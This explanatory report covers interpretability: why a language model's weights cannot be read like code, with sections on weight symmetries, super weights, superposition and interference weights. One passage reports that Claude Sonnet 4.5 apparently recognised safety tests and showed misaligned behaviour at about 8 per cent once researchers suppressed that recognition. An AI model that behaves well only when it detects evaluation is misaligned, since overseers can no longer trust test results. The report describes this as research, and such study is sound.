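# Why large language models are not debugged weight by weight, and what is used instead

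## What are a model's weights, and what would debugging them mean?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and a chatbot produces its answers by repeating that step many times. The quality of its predictions depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) puts the count at billions or even trillions. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets their values. Developers start with random weights and run the model on huge amounts of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights after each prediction so that the correct answer becomes slightly more likely.

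Language models have faults, such as inventing references or giving dangerous advice. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer searches the code for the line responsible. Almost nobody debugs a language model the equivalent way, by searching its weights for a bad number, because the weights don't explain what the model does. Anyone with a copy of a model can print out every weight in it, but as Quanta Magazine reports, even the complete list and a record of everything the model computes on a given prompt do not provide an explanation.

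### Weights and activations

Suppose one layer of a network takes in two numbers and turns them into two others. It does this with four weights in a grid: 3 and −1 in the top row, 0.5 and 2 in the bottom row. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, the layer computes

- 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5
- 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3

This is a matrix multiplication, and most of a language model's computation is the same operation on far larger grids. The results, 5 and 3, are activations, which are numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. If the inputs are 1 and 4 instead, the activations become −1 and 8.5, but the four weights stay the same. Between multiplications, a network applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero, which would turn the −1 into 0. Without such a rule, any series of multiplications would be equivalent to a single one.

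The −1 in the top row subtracts one from the first output for each unit of the second input. Whether that is a piece of knowledge, a mistake or an accident depends on what the second input and the first output stand for, which the grid doesn't show.

### A transformer in outline

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a form suited to reverse-engineering a model.

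A tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A matrix of weights, called the embedding, then assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

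Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by one weight matrix to get a "value" vector. It then forms a weighted mixture of the values at the current and earlier positions, multiplies the mixture by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Two more matrices set the proportions of the mixture. One produces a "query" at the current position, and the other produces a "key" at every position the head can draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its share of the mixture.

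The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, multiplies by another matrix and adds the output back to the stream. The numbers the function produces are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

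After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 per cent gives a loss of 4.6, in units called nats. The training algorithm uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. It then moves all the weights slightly in those directions, without specifying what any single weight is for.

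Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding leads straight to the unembedding and the whole model is the product of those two matrices. It has access only to the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A person can read every entry in that product because each one links two known tokens, whereas most weights in a model with layers link things that have no name.

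### Features and circuits

The missing names would refer to what researchers call features, the properties of the input that a network represents. A network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, and labelled the proposal speculative. Its best example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture that activated one of these curve detectors, the detector gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. When they searched for the image that would activate a detector most strongly, they got curves.

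A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one, and the large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one detects pieces of the curve in the right places. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation by setting the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Researchers have therefore worked out an algorithm from a network's weights at least once, but they had first identified what the neurons at both ends detected, and they still could not explain many of the smaller weights.

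Transformers also have circuits. In models with at least two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that continue repeated patterns, which they named induction heads. In the sequence "A B A B A", a head in an earlier layer marks each B as following an A. An induction head in a later layer uses those marks to find a B that followed an A, and raises the probability that the next token is B.

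### The comparison with a compiled program

Software engineers sometimes have to work out what a program does without its source code, using only the binary, the raw instructions that the processor executes. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) likened a neural network's weights to these compiled instructions. Chris Olah, who worked on that article, extended the comparison in an informal 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In his version, the weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

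Testing cannot cover everything a model might do, because even a small vocabulary of 4,096 tokens allows more than 10³⁶ different ten-token prompts. Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test, but programmers can still understand their programs because the code is a finite description of what happens with every input. A model's weights are a finite description in the same sense, which is a reason to study them if anyone can interpret them.

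It also explains why researchers who want to understand weights spend so much time on activations. The instruction y = x + 5 is meaningless unless you know what x and y are. Olah argues that a weight likewise has meaning only through the activations it connects, so finding the variables is arguably the central task. He expected this to be hard, comparable to reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

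But the comparison fails in several ways. A byte of computer memory usually holds one thing, whereas many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers also do not agree on what counts as a feature, while every variable in a program has a definition that someone wrote down. Olah rejects the loosest definition, any function of the input, because it would make an arbitrary "car and cat detector" as much a feature as a car detector. He prefers to describe features as the independent units that a representation divides into, but admits that this is fuzzy.

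The residual stream has no fixed addresses. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In the small grid from earlier, rotating the input (2, 1) by about 53 degrees gives (0.4, 2.2). If the weights 3, −1, 0.5 and 2 are replaced with 2.6, 1.8, −1.3 and 1.6, the outputs are still 5 and 3, even though the weight that was −1 is now 1.8. The same new weights preserve the outputs for any other input rotated in the same way. A programmer can also move a variable to another address, but it remains a single variable, whereas a rotation mixes the stream's coordinates together.

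Two further differences between weights and program code matter when looking for a fault. Some weights do nothing useful and exist only as a by-product of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, yet they still affect the output, unlike dead code, which never runs. Networks also contain duplicates and backups. Quanta Magazine describes cases where researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function.

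### Who is trying to read the program

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that pursues this comparison. Olah coined the name around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the dominant technique at the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. The name has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it. The narrow technical sense means explaining a network through the causal mechanisms inside it, and the broad technical sense means any study of a model's internals. The other two senses refer to groups of people. The narrow cultural sense covers the community that grew up around Olah's articles and Anthropic's later ones, drew many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and shared most of its results on forums and blogs until mid-2023. The broad cultural sense covers everyone who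 works on interpretability.

Specialists in natural language processing had been probing the internals of language models since about 2016, and the distinction partly reflects complaints from some of them that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately counts that earlier and parallel work as part of the field. This report does the same because several of the methods in the coming sections began outside the narrow community.

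Interpretability researchers are interested in raw weights, even though they have largely neglected them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a binary back into readable source code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, calls the weights a network's most natural global components, because a weight describes the effect of one unit on another in every context. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, complains in its *Paper Summary* (2026) that the field has mostly studied activations, which do not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

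The stated aim is to explain what the weights compute, but researchers disagree about how to do it. Many first look for features in the activations, then ask how the weights connect them. Goodfire's researchers split the weights into simple parts, a method called parameter decomposition. Others train new models with very few connections. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written by an OpenAI researcher in a personal capacity, defends the goal of complete understanding by comparing it to a proper debugger. Without a debugger, a programmer inserts print statements, learns a little at a time, and may form a misleading picture. One commenter replied that full understanding is out of reach even for a single question about a model, because a perfect answer requires proof that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it.

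Google DeepMind's team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team cited disappointing progress and persistent errors in the methods for extracting features. Its favourite counterexample came from Anthropic, whose tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests, so they subtracted from its activations a direction associated with that recognition. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. They found this direction using one contrasting pair of prompts and did not need to read any weights. The DeepMind team does not call its broader programme mechanistic interpretability, and it does not rule out that complete reverse engineering will work with more time.

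### Four tasks and four claims

Debugging involves several tasks. If a billing program charges tax twice, for example, the programmer finds the cause (a duplicated line), predicts that deleting the line will remove one of the charges, deletes it, and runs the rest of the tests to check for side effects.

Goodfire reports that researchers did all of this on the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters), though as a prank rather than to repair a real fault. They found a component of the weights that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". They predicted that if this component pushed the output towards the letter "o", the model would complete every emoticon as a shocked face. They made the edit without any training, and the model behaved as predicted. They then measured the edit's unintended effects, which were about as small as those of fine-tuning (further training on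 chosen examples), although fine-tuning performed better overall.

In practice, locating a fault and repairing it often happen separately. Retraining can repair a fault that nobody has located, and researchers can find a cause they have no safe way to remove. Debugging also requires a specification of correct behavior. Billing software has one, but the only specification this kind of training enforces is a low loss, and a model may lower its loss by repeating a popular misconception.

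When people say that debugging a model at the level of its weights is impractical, they may mean any of the following:

- People cannot read raw weights. Someone who looks at the numbers cannot tell what they do.
- Machines cannot read them either, so no automatic search through the weights would yield an explanation.
- Weights stay unreadable after a change of basis, that is, even when someone rewrites them as connections between features.
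- Nobody can usefully edit weights to fix a fault without damaging something else.

These claims can be true or false independently of one another. Training changes weights without anyone understanding them, so it might be possible to edit weights that no one can read. Researchers could read the curve detectors' weights once they knew which features those weights connected, but the detectors were part of an image classifier, and language models could be different. The next sections test all four claims, starting with what happens when a person tries to read the raw numbers.

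## Why can the weights not be read one by one?

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards, has about 8 billion weights. Someone who looked at one weight per second, day and night, would need about 250 years to see them all. OLMo-1B, a research model with 1.28 billion weights, would still take 40 years.

Speed is a smaller obstacle than the lack of any way to look up what a weight means. A computer running the model uses nearly all of these weights for each new token, and it can easily sort them or list the largest, but it cannot look up what a 0.02 in the middle of a matrix means. No one can compile a fixed dictionary of what each position means, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model.

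### Different weights, same model

A network with a single neuron can multiply its input by a first weight, replace a negative result with zero (a rule called ReLU), and multiply by a second weight. With weights of 2 and 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. With weights of 6 and 1, it becomes 30 and stays 30. Any negative input gives zero in both cases. The two networks give the same output for every input, because multiplying the first weight by a positive number and dividing the second by the same number cancels out. Only the product of the two weights, 6, affects the output.

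Many current language models use a more complicated neuron. In the Llama design, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. The layer passes the result of one set through a curved function, then multiplies it by the result of the other. The curve rules out rescaling the first set, but multiplying the second set by any number except zero and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. That number can be negative, so the sign of a weight is also partly a matter of convention.

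The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. If you swap two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of just 100 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the layers of a large model have thousands of neurons. You can also swap attention heads, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out.

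When two models of the same design start from different random weights, the number at a given position in one has no particular relation to the number at the same position in the other. A list of what each position does in one model would therefore be useless for the other. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes how reordering can make two models look far apart even if they compute the same thing. Researchers who want to blend two trained networks therefore match up their neurons first, because the intermediate blends often work well only after that.

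Attention heads allow much more rewriting. A head compares a query with a key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. For the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 5), this gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Suppose someone changes the weights to add every query's second number to its first and subtract every key's first number from its second. The query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (2, 3), and the result is still 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11.

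In general, let W_Q be the matrix that produces queries and W_K the matrix that produces keys. Replace W_Q with A·W_Q, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K, the inverse transpose of A times W_K. The comparison depends only on the product W_Qᵀ·W_K, and

(A·W_Q)ᵀ · (A⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K = W_Qᵀ·Aᵀ·(A⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K = W_Qᵀ·W_K

If each query has 128 numbers, a common size, A has 16,384 entries that one can choose almost freely. The matrices that produce a head's values and its output, W_V and W_O, allow the same freedom.

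Many current models restrict the choice of A by using rotary position encoding. This method rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. Because the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, most choices of A no longer cancel. Tran and colleagues show that A can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128-number queries, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

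Even so, rotating a single pair changes two whole rows of W_Q and two of W_K, so rotary encoding does not give individual entries a fixed meaning. It also leaves the freedom in W_V and W_O intact. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rewrites a model's weights to make them easier to compress, uses that freedom but not the little that remains in the queries and keys. In many recent models, several heads share one set of values, so they must also share the same rewriting.

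### What stays the same

The weights still have meaning even though single entries are arbitrary, because certain products of matrices stay the same through all these changes. For an attention head, these products are W_Qᵀ·W_K and W_O·W_V (with rotary encoding, the first also includes the rotation for each distance between tokens). Rotating the residual stream still changes both products. Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices removes this last ambiguity, because the rows and columns then correspond to tokens.

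For transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues rewrote each attention head as two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly the head attends from each token to each earlier token, and the other shows which next tokens that attention makes more likely.

Some of the model's errors can even be found in the tables. One head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But attending to "keep" has the same effect whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A person can find the cause of this error by reading products of weights, without running the model.

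But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which would take another 80 years to read at one per second. The researchers searched for the largest entries and used summary statistics of whole matrices. One statistic, based on eigenvalues, suggested that 10 of the 12 heads in a model mostly copied earlier tokens. The researchers also warned that an entry of zero might only mean that another head was already doing the job.

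In a deeper model, most layers receive a mixture of what earlier layers have written, so not everything can be named by a token. Products of weights between features can also contain interference weights, an unavoidable result of superposition. The argument from rewriting rules out reading entries one at a time, whether by a person or a machine, but not every analysis of weights.

### Neurons with several jobs and jobs with several heads

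An MLP allows less rewriting than an attention head, because its non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. One can reorder the neurons and rescale some of their weights, but one cannot mix them together, as one can with the numbers in a query. Neurons are therefore better candidates for units with a fixed meaning. If each neuron detected a single thing, people could read the weights between neurons as Olah and colleagues read the weights between curve detectors.

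Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. If a weight of 0.8 connected it to a later neuron that detects vehicles, the weight would make sense for cars, but it would also activate the vehicle detector when the picture contained a cat, unless other weights cancelled the effect. Nobody could tell from the 0.8 alone which of these inputs the weight is for.

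Language models pose the same problem. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), who looked for neurons that store particular kinds of fact. They found that each kind depends on many neurons, that different kinds share neurons, and that switching off the neurons for one kind can damage another. Deleting a line of code about capital cities would not be expected to affect a program's information about who founded which company, but editing neurons carries that sort of risk.

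According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), individual attention heads are also polysemantic, and a model may spread a single representation across several heads or even several layers. Induction heads are a simple example of a computation that needs more than one head, since they depend on information that a head in an earlier layer writes to the residual stream. Someone who studied only the induction head's weights could find that it responds to a certain direction in the stream, but would also need to read the earlier head's weights to learn what that direction means.

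### Removing and rounding weights

Another reason not to look for one faulty number is that most single weights matter very little. The evidence comes mainly from engineers who want models to run on cheaper hardware. They set some of the weights to zero (pruning) or store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation). They often measure the damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens.

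Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 result that one can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a pretrained model's weights without retraining, starting with the smallest. Performance falls sharply if one removes too many. *Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity (OWL)* (2024) removes different shares from different layers to limit the damage. With 70 per cent of the weights removed, its best results for the first Llama models and one other model had perplexities between 8 and 22, whereas the smallest of those Llama models has a perplexity below 6 when intact. A model can therefore lose almost any small group of its weights, but not most of them at once.

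Quantisation changes nearly every weight slightly by rounding it. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values, while 3 bits allow only eight. Cui and Wang (2024) reported in *Cherry on Top* that a 3-bit version of the chatbot Vicuna-1.5 performed competitively with the 16-bit original, provided that a set of critical weights stayed at high precision. Milder rounding is now routine. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues used 8 bits for some of their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B because the 16-bit version left too little memory on their hardware.

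The pruning percentages and the 3-bit result come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may tolerate less pruning and rounding. The results are also averages, so a change that barely affects perplexity could still alter how a model responds to some rare request, which may be where the fault is. They do show that the exact value of a typical weight makes little difference to general performance, so searching for a wrong digit, as one might in a spreadsheet, is unlikely to explain much.

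### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception, single weights whose removal ruins a model. The paper compares setting one such weight in Llama-7B to zero with removing the 7,000 largest other weights. The comparison uses average accuracy over seven standard tests and perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Version of Llama-7B | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
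|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight, but with its main activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The last row reflects how the super weight works. It sits in an early MLP layer, in the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. One of the layer's neurons has an unusually large activation for certain tokens, and the super weight amplifies it into an enormous value in the stream. That value persists through most of the model. Sun and colleagues found that late layers then cancel it. With the super weight removed, restoring the value by hand recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways.

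One effect of the super weight is to suppress common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent.

Yu and colleagues found super weights by running a single prompt through the model, not by reading the weights. They looked for an MLP layer where one input to the final matrix spiked and one output did too. The position of the input spike gives the super weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

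A weight's size is a much poorer guide to its importance. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models at the positions Yu's team had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix, with no measurable effect. They take this as a sign that not all models have super weights. But the second group may have super weights that a search by size missed, especially since Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, has some.

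A weight's size is a misleading guide to its importance, partly because weights can be rescaled without changing the model's output. If someone multiplies a neuron's second set of incoming weights by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, an outgoing super weight shrinks to a tenth of its size, but deleting it does exactly as much damage as before. The super weight is also a single number only in the basis that training produced. Rotating the residual stream would spread its effect over a whole column of numbers, again without changing the output.

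The evidence is mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel (2025) describes an informal test of individual weights in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. Several mixture-of-experts models had candidate super weights, but only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when he zeroed them. He notes that the others may have super weights where he did not look.

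A super weight is the closest thing in a language model to a single line of code that crashes the program. But nobody has traced an invented reference or dangerous advice to one, and its role seems general rather than tied to particular knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress the enormous values without making the model worse at predicting text. This suggests that models depend on these values as a side effect of their usual design.

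Super weights are not useful places to make repairs either. Subramanian and colleagues retrained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, in sets of 100 to 8,192. They call all of these super weights, a much looser use of the term than Yu's. Accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. When they instead retrained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix, accuracy rose to 64 per cent, although they ran that comparison only once.

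## Why do large weights mislead even when the features are known?

Researchers could interpret the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors once they knew what the neurons at both ends detected. In language models, the same approach misleads even if researchers identify the features perfectly, because some of the largest weights between features are useless by-products of superposition.

### Five features in two dimensions

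In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the directions for the tokens have to overlap.

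A neuron can be polysemantic even if the model doesn't use superposition. Two features at right angles to each other don't overlap, but if they lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single method of reading them must still recover each feature to within a chosen error.

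Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their toy model takes a list of feature values, x, squeezes it into a shorter list, h, and tries to restore the original:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The constants in b are called biases. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ match x.

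With five features and two dimensions, which features the model stores depends on how often they are active. If they are active nearly all the time, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is active 5 per cent of the time and all five matter equally, the model keeps all of them and arranges their directions in a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and other pairs are 144 degrees apart. The product Wᵀ·W is a five-by-five table of weights from each feature in x to each feature in x′. If every direction has length 1, each entry is the cosine of the angle between two directions. That gives 1 from a feature to itself, 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between other pairs. The task requires ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is impossible because at most two directions in a plane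 can be at right angles to each other.

The bias and the ReLU limit the damage. Suppose that every bias is −0.31 and that only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Its own output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which the ReLU turns into 0. The feature comes back alone, though too weak. Some pairs of features cause more trouble:

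| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 3 were both present, but they cancel each other out in the model's output because 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 is below zero. Feature 2 receives 0.31 from each of them and comes out at 0.31, even though it was absent.

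Superposition is still worthwhile here because features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, exactly one is active on about 20 per cent of inputs, and two or more are active on about 2 per cent. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81 per cent of inputs. Superposition also requires the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found that without it, storing extra features never improves the model, because nothing removes the interference.

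Trained models also correct the weak output of 0.69 by lengthening the directions. In this pentagon, a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 restore a lone feature's output to exactly 1. But the unwanted weights also grow, to 0.45 and −1.17, compared with 1.45 for the weights connecting each feature to its own output.

### Virtual weights and interference weights

The entries of Wᵀ·W are virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one unit on a later one, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. The pentagon model has ten weights in W but 25 virtual weights. Five of these each connect one feature to its own output. Most of the other 20 are interference weights, which arise unavoidably from superposition and are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour.

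Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) extended the idea to connections between layers. If two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. Suppose both layers use the pentagon, and the network has learned a single connection of strength 1, from feature 1 in the first layer to feature 1 in the second. The virtual weight between any other pair is the source's overlap with feature 1 in the first layer multiplied by the target's overlap with feature 1 in the second. As a result, all 25 virtual weights are non-zero. Four of them equal 0.65 (−0.81 × −0.81), although they link features that the network never learned to connect.

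Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked for ways to tell real weights from interference weights. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to place low confidence in its claims. In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

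In a harder version, the model had to imitate a random set of connections among 128 features using only 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights then had much the same range of sizes, so no size cut-off could separate them. Anthropic's researchers had already noticed a similar overlap in a one-layer language model, in the output weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

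Larger models have odd-looking weights too. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to variants of the word "all". The tokens with the strongest weights to it include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have no apparent connection to "all". But when the researchers traced the model's computation on a real prompt, two of the feature's strong connections to earlier features also appeared, so not all of its large weights were meaningless.

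Overlap between features is sometimes useful rather than noisy. In the pentagon, two neighbouring features restore each other to full strength. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that if features tend to occur together, a model can arrange them so that each one's overlap adds useful signal to the others. We therefore can't identify an interference weight from the geometry alone.

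### Two definitions and their cost

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. In the first, it is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, the value it would have if the model had room for every feature. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and real if removing it raises the loss.

The definitions can disagree. In the pentagon with longer directions, each feature's weight to its own output is 1.45. The first definition splits this into an ideal weight of 1 and an excess of 0.45, while the second treats the whole weight as real because removing it would destroy the feature. The definitions agree about the weights of −0.81 in the original pentagon. Under the first, the ideal weight is zero. Under the second, what matters is the effect of removal, and when features 1 and 3 are both active, removing the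 weight from feature 3 to feature 1 brings feature 1 back at 0.69.

Both definitions are impractical to apply to every weight in a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic extracts tens of millions of features from its models, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. The first definition would require storing all of these and then training them on large amounts of data. The second needs less memory but requires a separate measurement of the loss for each weight. At a thousand measurements per second, that would take more than 3,000 years.

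The note therefore considers scores that take less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect, or how often it has any effect. Researchers can test these scores on toy models, where the right answer is known, or on a small sample of weights from a large model.

### Interference in a trained model

A strange weight may be interference, or it may reflect something the model has learned that the person reading it doesn't know. In a Transformer Circuits Thread study of a tiny language model, Turner, Wu and Batson set out to measure the difference. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and about 2.9 million weights on English text and code. They chose one layer partly because input tokens and output logits already have names, so only the MLP needed new features. They extracted these with a transcoder, a network that predicts the MLP's output from its input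 through sparse features.

They then worked out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model's residual stream has 256 dimensions, so its embedding and unembedding together need only about 2 million weights. Writing that path out as direct connections from 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to 4,096 logits takes 21 million virtual weights. The paths through the attention heads and the MLP bring the total to about 331 million, more than 100 times the size of the original model. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if one adds a correction for the transcoder's errors.

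The researchers' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", from an all-capitals title in the training text. After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E". The direct path from the current token and position favoured "Mrs", the attention path favoured "ely", and the MLP path favoured "ATION". Only "E" scored fairly highly on all three paths.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits favours "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Training would not be expected to produce such a weight if it could set each virtual weight separately. Turner and colleagues take the weight as evidence of superposition. Poor feature extraction cannot be the cause, because the features here are tokens, which are known without any feature-finding method.

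A bad virtual weight is hard to repair even after it has been found. A virtual weight is computed by multiplying the model's matrices, so no single number in the model corresponds to it. Adjusting the embedding of "IN" to weaken its link to "utions" would also change its links to thousands of other tokens.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

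For a weight w that leads to a single logit, effectiveness is

½ · w² · average of s² · p · (1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is always very unlikely when its source is active. Suppose a weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million. On that occasion it contributes about 0.0000045 to the average. A weight that adds only 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30 per cent contributes 0.105, over 20,000 times as much.

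The helpfulness of that second weight depends on how often its token is correct. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't. If the model always gives the token a 30 per cent probability, the weight helps overall only when the token is correct more than about 21 per cent of the time. In the trained model, too, single weights typically help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. The researchers estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens, but estimated helpfulness across the whole model for only a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

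The weight from "IN" to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower on effectiveness than the highest-scoring weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

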